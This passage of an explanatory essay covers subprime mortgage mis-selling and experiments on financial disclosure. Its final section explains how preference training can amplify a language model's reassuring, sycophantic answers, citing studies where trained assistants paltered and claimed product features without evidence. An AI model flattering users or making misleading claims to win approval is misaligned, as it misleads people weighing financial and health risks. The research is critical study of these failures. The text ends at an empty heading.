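Only 238 people in the survey had adjustable-rate loans, and the economists compared groups rather than checking each borrower's answer against their contract. Some people may have known the terms when they signed and since forgotten them. The survey also came before the subprime boom. Even so, people tended to err in the reassuring direction, thinking their rates could rise less than they really could. The published version, *Do borrowers know their mortgage terms?* (Bucks and Pence, 2008), adds that borrowers who faced the largest possible increases were less likely to know their terms.

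In *Why Don't ARM Borrowers Understand their Interest Rates?*, Pence considers whether people ignored the caps because they had little at stake, but finds it more plausible that they knew little about finance or focused on the next few payments. Pence thinks better information can help with the lack of knowledge, but not with the short-term focus. A family that badly needs money this month may understand the reset and still sign. Later experiments tested whether clearer mortgage forms helped.

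### Did the resets cause the defaults?

Foote and colleagues found no jump in defaults on 2/28 loans when the payments rose. Defaults should have jumped then if sellers had trapped borrowers with payments that were bound to become unaffordable.

| Loan made in | First rate | Rate after two years | Share of borrowers in arrears |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7.5% | 11.4% | Lowest |
| January 2006 | 8.5% | 9.9% | Higher |
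| January 2007 | Not stated | No increase | Highest |

The 2007 borrowers faced no increase because market interest rates had fallen by the time their loans reset, yet they did worst. They had bought when house prices were near their peak.

Across all types of mortgage, only 12% of borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010 had a higher payment when they first fell behind than when they took out the loan, while 84% had the same payment. Of the foreclosed loans, 59% had fixed rates. A fixed rate did not protect subprime borrowers much either. Among those who took fixed-rate loans between 2005 and 2007, 48% fell at least 90 days behind, compared with 53% of those with adjustable rates.

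Falling house prices can lead borrowers to default even when their payments have not changed. A homeowner who loses a job while prices are rising can sell the house and repay the lender. If the house is worth less than the debt, selling it won't raise enough to repay the loan, and the homeowner may have no alternative to foreclosure.

### Optimism inside the industry

Foote and colleagues conclude that borrowers, lenders and investors shared a mistaken belief about house prices. Their best evidence is a report published in August 2005, in which analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers forecast the losses on a pool of subprime loans under several assumptions about prices.

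| Annual change in house prices | Probability | Forecast loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 5% or more | 80% | 1% to 6% |
| No change | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall of 5% | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts understood the risk. Loans from about that time later lost an estimated 22%, after house prices fell further than in the analysts' worst case. But they underestimated how likely a fall was. One bad outcome cannot prove that a 5% forecast was badly calibrated, but they had little historical reason for confidence, since prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. Even these optimistic analysts saw a one-in-five chance that prices would stand still or fall, which borrowers did not hear about if they were told only "you can refinance".

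People in the industry also risked their own money. Executives at Bear Stearns, the bank most closely associated with subprime lending, had invested heavily in two of its funds that collapsed in 2007. Of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008, six owned companies that made the loans. People who knew that the loans were bad would probably not have kept so many of them.

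Credit ratings reassured investors. The top grade, AAA, signals almost no risk of loss. Banks divided the income from each pool of mortgages into slices, and the lower slices absorbed losses first. If those slices made up 20% of the pool and a foreclosed house recovered half its loan, 40% of the borrowers could lose their homes before investors in the AAA slices lost anything. This protection mostly worked, and investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA mortgage bonds created in 2006. But banks also bundled the lower slices of many pools into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations, and obtained AAA ratings for the top slices of these bundles. Investors lost money on about 90% of those top slices. The banks paid the rating agencies in both cases, so that conflict of interest cannot by itself explain why the bundles' ratings did so much worse. Foote and colleagues attribute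 the difference to the analysts' methods. Analysts of the mortgage bonds modelled how homeowners would behave if house prices fell, while analysts of the bundles relied on past data, in which the lower slices had never all failed together because prices had not fallen nationwide.

### Deception or shared error

The evidence of deception and the evidence of optimism mostly concern different harms. Hidden commissions and undisclosed reset rates help explain why people paid too much for their loans. They don't explain the surge in defaults well, because defaults rose among both fixed-rate and adjustable-rate borrowers once house prices fell. Shared optimism explains the defaults better, but it doesn't excuse a broker who charged twice for the same work.

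Foote and colleagues' 12% figure puts an upper limit on how many foreclosures rising payments could have caused, but it does not measure the effect of reassurance. A family whose broker persuaded them that prices always rise might have bought a house they could barely afford, then lost it while still on the original payment, which would put them among the 84%.

The bankers' losses are also weak evidence of what brokers believed, because a broker collected the fee when the loan closed and lost nothing if the borrower defaulted. Many brokers may have sincerely expected house prices to rise, but they would have earned the same fees if they had only pretended to.

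Foote and colleagues argue that people who know less than the seller can usually protect themselves, just as a buyer can offer little for a used car with a broken odometer. Their argument is more convincing for professional investors, who had detailed data on the loans, than for the home buyers in Woodward and Hall's study, some of whom probably thought the broker was shopping on their behalf. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short reply to Foote and colleagues, asks where ordinary households were supposed to get a sound forecast of house prices, and says the professionals' mistakes do not excuse the regulators.

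A borrower can therefore receive the same false reassurance from an adviser who profits by deceiving and from one who is honestly mistaken. If the adviser is deceiving, it makes sense to change how advisers are paid, require the reset rate to appear beside the initial rate, and punish those who hide it. US law later barred lenders from tying a broker's pay to the interest rate.

These measures do much less about honest mistakes. After the crisis, Congress required lenders to keep 5% of the risk on certain mortgages, so that they would lose money on bad ones. Foote and colleagues calculated that under this rule, lenders would have kept about $40 billion of the subprime loans from 2006 and 2007 and lost about $14 billion on them. At least eight firms each lost more than that without the rule, so fear of losses had not made them careful. Warning borrowers about the reset would not have helped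 much either if they and their brokers expected to refinance before it came.

When an adviser sincerely believes a wrong forecast, somebody else needs to question it. For a subprime mortgage, that meant asking whether the family could keep the house if prices fell by 20% and one earner lost a job. Foote and colleagues note that none of the new mortgage forms regulators had proposed by 2012 included a warning that the house might soon be worth much less than the loan. It is useful to ask an AI model the same question, even if the model earns no commission, because it can still repeat a forecast that nearly everyone believes.

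## What experiments with financial disclosure found

Disclosure is information about costs, risks or the adviser's interests that a firm must give the customer. Lawmakers have long relied on it to protect people from misleading sales. Buyers of payment protection insurance and subprime mortgages often received it too late, so their losses do not show that better disclosure would have failed. Experiments have tested disclosure more directly and found that a well-designed form can help people understand what a loan costs, but that telling them truthfully how an adviser is paid can lead them to make worse choices.

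### Redesigned mortgage forms

In 2005 Lacko and Pappalardo, two economists at the Federal Trade Commission, tested whether a better form would help American borrowers understand their loans (*Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures*, 2007). They recruited 819 people in 12 places who had recently taken out a mortgage, about half of them from subprime lenders. Each person received the paperwork for two invented loans and answered questions about their costs. Half the participants used the forms then in force, and the rest used a three-page prototype that summarised all the main costs on its first page and left out whatever the economists judged unimportant or confusing.

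People given the existing forms answered 61% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 80% for people given the prototype. The gap would probably have been wider if the existing forms had contained only what the law required, but the economists used a fuller version, common among lenders, that also gave the interest rate and the total monthly payment.

| What people failed to identify | Existing forms | Prototype |
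|---|---|---|
| Total up-front charges | 87% | 22% |
| Charges for optional credit insurance | 74% | 30% |
| Penalty for refinancing after two years | 68% | 44% |
| Amount borrowed | 51% | 13% |
| Which of the two loans cost less | 37% | 24% |
| A large final payment | 30% | 30% |

Credit insurance is the American counterpart of British payment protection insurance. Nearly three-quarters of the participants who read the existing forms did not notice that they would be paying for it. The prototype form named the charge and stated that the loan did not depend on buying the insurance, and most people who read it noticed the charge. This is the closest evidence that seeing a clear document in time would have helped buyers of the British policies. But these participants had no salesperson telling them they didn't need to read the forms.

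With the existing forms, subprime borrowers answered 59.6% of the questions correctly, only slightly less than the 62% for borrowers with better credit. The economists also interviewed 36 recent borrowers, who brought their loan papers. Many had a more expensive loan than they believed or a penalty they did not know about, and some apparently found this out during the interview. Several of them had spent a long time comparing offers.

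The prototype covered only fixed-rate loans, so the study does not show whether a form could have made the reset on a 2/28 mortgage clear. It also measured understanding more than choice. Even with the better form, a quarter of people answered incorrectly when asked which loan cost less, the question closest to a real decision. Lacko called the prototype "a starting point for the discussion" in the Los Angeles Times' *Confusion rife for borrowers, study finds*.

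### Telling borrowers what the broker earns

The same two economists had already tested a disclosure that made choices worse. In 2002 the US housing department proposed that mortgage brokers disclose in their early cost estimates the yield-spread premium, a commission that rose with the borrower's interest rate. Lenders that dealt directly with borrowers would not have to disclose anything similar, even if they earned just as much from a higher rate.

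For *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition* (2004), Lacko and Pappalardo randomly divided about 500 recent mortgage customers into five groups. All of them saw the costs of two invented loans. Three groups also saw a version of the premium disclosure beside one loan, and the other two saw no disclosure.

In the first comparison, the loan with the disclosed premium was cheaper. About 90% of people who saw no disclosure correctly identified it as cheaper, but only 63% to 72% of those who saw one did. The disclosure also affected choices. Between 16% and 27% of people who saw it said they would take the more expensive loan, compared with at most 3% of those who didn't.

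In the second comparison, the two loans cost the same. Almost everyone who didn't see the disclosure noticed this (95% and 99% in the two groups), but about half of those who saw it did (49% to 57%). Most of those who wrongly thought one loan was cheaper picked the one with no premium beside it.

Participants seem to have treated the premium as an extra charge, although the lender pays it and the borrower's cost is already in the interest rate. Moving the disclosure to a second page did not solve the problem. The economists had shortened the forms, so participants were more likely to read the disclosure than a borrower with a full set of papers would be. In a real sale many people would miss it, which would reduce the harm without making the disclosure more useful.

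This result is compatible with Woodward and Hall's evidence that hidden premiums cost borrowers money, because participants in the experiment could not bargain over the broker's fee. They only had to compare two finished offers, and the total cost was enough to do that. Part of the harm may also have come from placing the disclosure beside only one loan, as the economists did not test a rule that covered both.

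### Advisers who disclose and then exaggerate

Disclosure may change the advice as well as the customer's response to it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain describes the experiment step by step in a dissertation of the same title.

The 147 participants, students at Carnegie Mellon University, each played either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined a jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and wrote an estimate. There were six jars. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate answer.

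In one group the advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two groups they had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimate was too high, with a maximum of $5.50 if it was more than $5 above the true value. Estimators in one of these two groups weren't told about the conflict. Those in the other saw a line in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid.

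| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

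Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, so their errors were larger.

Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more when a conflict of interest is disclosed. They may inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later studied both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

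The evidence about the advisers is stronger than the evidence about the estimators. Chance is unlikely to explain the advisers' extra exaggeration or the estimators' larger errors, but it could explain the extra discounting, and the fall in estimators' earnings is a borderline result. The task was also flawed because people tended to undervalue the jars, which held $18.16 on average. Honest advice was therefore too low, and discounting inflated advice could take an estimator further from the true value. The average answer in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, but individual answers were widely scattered around it.

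A second experiment addressed these problems. Cain and colleagues asked 261 people to estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, a task on which advisers without a conflict were fairly accurate. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a conflict again inflated their suggestions, most of all when they had disclosed the conflict. This time the estimators' discounting was statistically significant.

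People struggle to discount advice properly even when they know it is slanted. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the figure came from someone who wanted their answer to be too high, or too low. Students' answers shifted strongly toward the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

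Other experiments have produced results more favourable to disclosure. Church and Kuang (2009) found that it may reduce bias when clients can punish bad advice, and Koch and Schmidt (2010) found the same when adviser and client deal with each other repeatedly. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied coin-jar advisers with a reputation to protect, and suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

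The objection has some force in retail finance. Concern for reputation deters advisers from giving bad advice only if clients can eventually recognise it, and often they cannot. In an Australian study of 64 people who sought retirement advice, 86% thought the advice was good, while the regulator's assessors rated 3% of it as good.

### Why people follow advice they distrust

A customer who recognizes that advice is biased may still take it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which one stranger advised another on a choice between two dice. Each face of a die won a small prize. Nearly everyone preferred the prizes on die A (98% in a trial without advisers), and in most of the experiments the person choosing could read the full list of prizes.

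The first experiment involved 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh. When advisers had nothing at stake, 7% of choosers took die B, the worse of two dice. Other advisers won a roll of their own only if the chooser took B, and most of them recommended it. B was taken by 42% of choosers when these advisers did not disclose their interest, and by 76% when they did.

The disclosure worked as a warning, in that choosers who received it were less inclined to think the adviser had put their interests first. But a statement like "I get nothing if you choose die A" can also sound like a request, and these choosers felt more pressure to help the adviser and found it more uncomfortable to refuse. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the discomfort of turning down a beggar face to face.

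Generosity is a less likely explanation. In the first experiment, choosers who heard the disclosure were less pleased with their choice, and in later ones fewer people gave in when they could decide in private, although the adviser still stood to gain. Even with larger prizes, including a top prize of $50, disclosure raised the share who took the worse die from 30% to 75%. When only the adviser knew one of the prizes on each die, disclosure raised the share from 55% to 82%.

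The fourth and fifth experiments looked for ways to relieve the pressure.

| How choosers learned of the conflict, and how they decided | Share who took the worse die |
|---|---|
| *Fourth experiment, 126 pairs* | |
| From the adviser | 77% |
| From the organisers, with the adviser's knowledge | 60% |
| From the organisers, without the adviser's knowledge | 43% |
| *Fifth experiment, 139 pairs* | |
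| From the adviser, deciding in the adviser's presence | 71% |
| The same people, after reconsidering alone | 41% |
| From the adviser, deciding alone from the start | 42% |
| No disclosure, deciding alone | 12% |

Disclosure did less harm when it came from a third party, or when people could decide or reconsider alone, but none of these measures made it better than no disclosure. Even among people who decided alone, disclosure raised the share who chose badly from 12% to 42%.

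However, the design gave disclosure little chance to help. Choosers could already see which die was better, so they did not need to know about the adviser's motive. In a real sale, the commission may be the only clue that something is wrong. The mystery prize partly recreated this situation, but it hid only one prize in six. People also lose less by giving up a voucher to avoid an awkward moment than by accepting a bad mortgage for the same reason, though real advisers have more to gain too and may press harder.

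Later studies found other ways disclosure can backfire. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports that people worry that refusing advice after a disclosure will look like an accusation. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018), readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and found the blogger more persuasive, although the effect weakened when they stopped to think about the disclosure. "Sponsored" labels in AI chats could also be mistaken for a sign of expertise, even though there is no human adviser to offend.

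### Payday loans priced in dollars

The best evidence that disclosure can change what people do with their own money comes from payday lending. A payday loan is a small loan due on the borrower's next payday, typically for a fee of $15 to $17 per $100. Borrowers who cannot repay often take out another loan and pay the fee again. In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) tested whether people would borrow less if they saw how these fees add up.

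A national lender let the economists print information on the envelopes it used to hand cash to borrowers. The experiment ran in 2008 in 77 shops across 11 states, and 1,441 borrowers agreed to take part. Each shop varied the envelopes by day in random order, and some customers received the ordinary envelope for comparison.

One envelope gave the cost of a $300 payday loan in dollars, which was $45 for two weeks or $270 for three months if the borrower kept renewing (six fees of $45). It also showed that owing the same sum on a credit card would cost $2.50 for two weeks and $15 for three months. Another compared annual interest rates, 443% for the payday loan and 16% for a credit card. A third showed how many times people typically renew a payday loan before paying it off.

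Bertrand and Morse found that borrowers with the ordinary envelope took a loan in 54% of the pay cycles over roughly the next four months. Showing borrowers the dollar figures lowered this by 5.9 percentage points, or about 11%. It also reduced the amount they borrowed per pay cycle by $55, from an average of $235, which would save about $8 or $9 in fees each time. The other two envelopes appeared to reduce borrowing less reliably, but the economists could not rule out that all three worked equally well. A savings planner included in some envelopes had no effect.

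The economists' telephone survey of 185 participants suggests why stating fees in dollars helped. About 40% said they did not know the fees for borrowing $300 for three months. Most of those who gave a figure named the posted fee for a single pay cycle, $45 to $51, and had not multiplied it by the number of pay cycles in three months.

Customers saw the envelope after they had agreed to the loan, so it could not affect that loan. But payday borrowers face the same decision again within weeks. The effect was stronger in the second pay cycle than in the first, probably because people needed time to find the money to repay.

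The lender's records could not show whether customers had gone to a competitor, so Bertrand and Morse looked separately at shops with few or no rivals nearby. The dollar envelope had about as large an effect there, but the samples were small, with only 66 people in areas with no competing shop. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a Credit Slips blog post, welcomes the study but raises a more serious reservation, that the lender did nothing in response. A lender that had to print such figures permanently might find ways to distract from them.

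### Warnings about risk

General warnings have a poorer record. ASIC and AFM's *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the Australian regulator and the Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), describes many of the tests. Dutch advertisements for consumer credit must carry the words "Caution! Borrowing money costs money". Within half a year, more than 80% of the population could recite the slogan, and in 2009 the AFM declared it a success. The AFM later ran experiments and found that the warning had no short-term effect on whether people clicked on loan advertisements, how they browsed, or what they chose when they requested a quote, though long-term effects remain possible.

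In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) tested risk warnings in promotional tweets, like those the National Audit Office had given as an example of compliance. In simulated social media feeds, people who saw the warnings searched for less information, understood the risks less well, and more often chose a less suitable product.

Official wording may reassure people. The AFM approves an investment prospectus if it is complete, consistent and clear, but does not check whether its contents are true. In 2016, 43% of Dutch retail investors thought approval meant the information was correct. A warning required by a regulator could similarly lead people to think somebody has vetted the product, although the FCA's result may have another cause.

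Stronger wording helps some people. In an American experiment with advertisements for investment funds, the standard disclaimer did not change anyone's expectations of returns. A blunter one, saying that funds with strong past results go on to underperform their peers, influenced people who knew little about investing. It had no effect on those who knew a lot, perhaps because they trusted their own judgment more. A warning that gave the share of a firm's own customers who had lost money would be even more specific and harder to dismiss as boilerplate.

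Some warnings give customers information they already have. Australian lenders must warn people that small loans are expensive. In 30 interviews with people who had taken out such loans or leased household goods, most interviewees already understood this, but they needed money urgently and had few alternatives. Customers misunderstand other warnings. Australian firms that give general advice must explain that it ignores the client's personal circumstances, yet 38% of people in one study thought the adviser had a duty to consider their finances.

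Numbers can mislead too. Credit card statements must show the minimum payment, and some people treat it as a suggested amount. In an experiment with hypothetical bills, FCA researchers removed the figure from an online payment screen, and people chose to repay nearly 20% more. American statements also show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years. Seeing that figure led some customers who had been paying in full to pay less.

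### The regulators' verdict and a reply

ASIC and the AFM conclude that disclosure is necessary but often not enough. They accept that it helps journalists, competitors and regulators monitor firms, and gives customers documents they can use in a dispute. But they object to using it as the default protection, because customers then have to overcome complex products and skilled selling by themselves. When ASIC announced the report, it said it was "calling time" on reliance on disclosure.

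A defender of disclosure could reply that researchers have mostly tested bad disclosures. The Dutch credit slogan contained nothing borrowers did not already know, and the American mortgage forms came from two separate laws. Lacko and Pappalardo (2008), in *Improving Mortgage Disclosures*, note that the official forms had not prevented deception in the lending cases their agency pursued, but their own prototype did far better. ASIC and the AFM chose case studies that illustrate the limits of disclosure, and acknowledge that the findings from each do not generalise.

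The quality of a disclosure document clearly matters, but shortening it is not always enough. In a test with 406 Australians, only 41% of those who received a two-page summary of home insurance policies picked the best one, no higher than the share among those who received the full documents. In a Dutch test with 384 investors, one bond was plainly better than the other two. The share who put all their money into it rose from 24% with a four-page summary prospectus to 34% with a three-page information sheet. Even with the information sheet, about two-thirds put at least some of their money in a worse bond, although no salesperson was involved.

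### What the effective disclosures had in common

The disclosures that helped most gave customers a fact about the product that they lacked and could use without further calculation. Payday borrowers already had the fee per $100 and the annual rate. The envelope added the total for three months, which is how long some of them would owe the money. The mortgage prototype likewise gave a total for up-front charges, so readers no longer had to find and add up the separate items. The warning "Borrowing money costs money" gives no figure, so borrowers still have to work out the cost themselves.

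People found facts about the adviser much harder to use. To correct for a commission, a client has to guess how much it has biased the advice, and the coin-jar estimators guessed too low. The mortgage customers counted the commission twice. A client who can compare the advice with an opinion from someone with no conflict of interest does not have to guess, and Sah and colleagues recommend making such opinions easier to get.

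Information also helped more when people could act on it and when the adviser wasn't watching. Payday borrowers could take the envelope home and had another decision to make by the next payday. Those who had described themselves as having good self-control responded more, so the information probably helped most when people could carry out a plan to borrow less. The people choosing dice did better once the adviser had left.

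No experiment has separated the effects of these features. Bertrand and Morse deliberately combined several ideas in each envelope, so they cannot tell whether the running total or the comparison with a credit card did more. The gains in understanding were much larger than the change in behaviour. The mortgage prototype cut the share of people who missed the up-front charges by 65 percentage points, while the best envelope cut borrowing by six. The two studies involved different people making different decisions, but a regulator that judges a warning by how well people remember it, as the AFM did in 2009, is likely to overrate its effect on behaviour.

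## Why trained models lean towards reassuring answers

A model can learn to reassure people without being paid commission. Developers train models on people's judgements of their answers, and people tend to mark down answers that express doubt. Training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit of reassurance.

### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a human rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by how likely a rater is to prefer them. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score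 higher, with a penalty for departing too far from how it answered before. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, so without the penalty the scores would soon become unreliable.

The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) to the power x. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, and equal scores give each answer an even chance of winning. Developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of −ln P(winner beats loser), which makes the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model.

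Rafailov and colleagues' own method trains the model directly on the choices, without a separate reward model. It optimises the same objective, so the arithmetic below applies to it too.

### From a 60% preference to a 98% habit

Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers about loan insurance and choose the more confident one 60% of the time. The odds of choosing it are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, so a reward model fitted to the log-odds of these choices would score it higher by ln(1.5), about 0.41.

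The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(reward / β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. For two answers this means

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

If the original model gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of the confident answer after training are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The trained model therefore gives that answer 98% of the time, although four in ten raters preferred the other one.

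| Penalty weight (β) | Confident answers, starting from 50% | Confident answers, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 37% |

With a weight of 1, a model that originally gave both answers equally often learns to give each one as often as raters prefer it. A lower weight exaggerates the raters' preference, but much less if the original model hardly ever gave the confident answer.

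By the same arithmetic, training can also favour the truth. If the confident answer is wrong, and raters pick the accurate answer 70% of the time when both have the same tone, the accurate answer leads by 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44, assuming the preferences for accuracy and confidence simply add up. Training then favours it by about 83 to 1. If raters pick the accurate answer only 55% of the time, the wrong answer leads by 0.20, and training favours it by about 8 to 1. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether raters can recognise bad advice, and they often can't when the advice is about risk.

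These calculations assume that the raters' choices fit the formula, that the reward model has learned them perfectly, that training reaches the exact solution, and that the answers differ only in the ways described. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note that reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and that limited computing power and model capacity keep training from reaching the ideal result. A few answers with extremely high scores can also make a model more likely to agree with the user, even when corrections score better on average. The 58 to 1 figure illustrates the mechanism and does not predict how any particular product behaves.

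### What raters and reward models favour

Experiments with reward models confirm that expressing doubt lowers an answer's score. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with an expression of certainty 0.82, and statements with a hedge −1.86. Human raters likewise marked down hedges and didn't favour expressions of certainty. "You'll be protected" may therefore do better in training than either "I'm certain you'll be protected" or "you may be protected".

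However, reward models do rate answers higher when they come with a high confidence score. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers, and the reward models consistently rated the version with the higher score above the other, whether or not the answer was good. Both papers tested reward models that newer ones have since replaced.

Raters also like agreement. The 2026 review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* describes work by Sharma and colleagues on models such as Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, which have long been superseded. In that work, answers that matched the user's stated view often earned higher ratings, and training for those ratings could make models less truthful. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief.

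Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

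They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept only the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common where the reward favoured agreement and rarer where it favoured correction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the reward favoured correction on most questions. The problem may be worse for personal advice than for quiz questions, because a reward model is less likely to identify the right answer.

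Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement. Raters may share the user's mistaken belief, or they may not share it but find a supportive answer kinder. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, as chat users do when they click a thumbs-up button, though nobody has tested this yet.

### Misleading claims after training

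*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when developers train a model for immediate user satisfaction. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. In the main experiment, an AI assistant helped a shopper who wanted a product with a particular feature. The shopper could see only the prices. The assistant had information about the products, but sometimes not about that feature.

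| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was there, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures are for Llama-3-8b, a small model. The middle row is closest to the loan-insurance example, where an assistant may not have seen the exclusions. In that row, most of the model's answers before training acknowledged a lack of information, but fewer than 10% did afterwards.

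Training did not seem to have confused the model about the facts. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice options, and compared these with its claims to shoppers. Their index of indifference to truth is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and claim. It is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. Training raised the index by about 0.29.

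Training also made the assistant's wording more misleading. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, rose by 57.8%, and empty rhetoric, or fluent language with no useful content, rose by 39.8%. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating also rose, to above 80%.

The estimated harm from each instance of paltering also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the experiment's scale of how well a purchase served the shopper. Empty rhetoric had no measurable effect on shoppers' decisions. A selective account of the facts is therefore probably more dangerous than padding or praise for someone asking about a risk.

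The experiment was designed to make satisfaction conflict with honesty, and it used two long-superseded models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same training increased each kind of misleading language by only 8% to 10%. Another AI model did the labelling and matched the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the humans often disagreed with each other about what counted as misleading.

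Asking GPT-4o-mini, another superseded model, to reason before it answered raised empty rhetoric by 20.9% and paltering by 11.5%. Instructions to serve a company's interests as well as the user's made the problem even worse.

### Does a warm manner cost accuracy?

Companies increasingly give their models a friendly manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how this affects accuracy in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (preprint 2025; *Nature*, April 2026). They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers more warmly without changing their content. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten answers.

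The warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average gap was 7.4 points, lower than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. It widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, and to 11 points when they stated a wrong belief. People often ask about a risk when they are upset or half convinced of a wrong belief, so an average over neutral questions may understate the problem.

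The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, gives the example of the myth that coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models dismiss it, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

A developer could easily miss the change, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest, Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, which suggests that the warmth caused the extra errors, not the additional training.

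Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They took three models of about eight billion parameters each, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and trained one version of each on the original answers from 15,870 ChatGPT conversations and another on warm rewrites of those answers. They also trained models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests.

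| Average change in accuracy across three models, in percentage points | ChatGPT answers, original tone | ChatGPT answers, warm tone | Examples resembling the tests, warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −7 | −6 | −1 |
| Medical questions | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| General knowledge | −7 | −7 | −1 |

Training on the original answers did as much harm as training on the warm ones. The researchers conclude that the harm came mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. The near-zero losses in the last column fit this explanation, though it isn't surprising that practice on similar questions protects a model's scores.

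Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on models with 32 billion parameters or more, and small models are easier to disrupt with extra training. They also used about a tenth as many conversations. Testing large models with a control that keeps the original tone would help settle the dispute.

Warmth did seem to affect honesty in the newer study. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also trained versions whose tone depended on the topic, such as professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. They tested whether models under pressure contradicted the beliefs they stated when not under pressure. In all six comparisons, across three models and both sets of training data, the uniformly warm version was less honest than the varied-tone version. The gaps ranged from 3 to 29 percentage points, but the test has only 125 questions,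 so the smallest gaps are weak evidence. In a single preliminary run, rewarding a model for empathy also reduced its honesty and factual recall.

Developers can therefore probably make a model warm without making it less accurate, but they have to check for honesty separately. However, a varied tone produced smaller and less reliable gains in empathy.

### Stated and actual confidence

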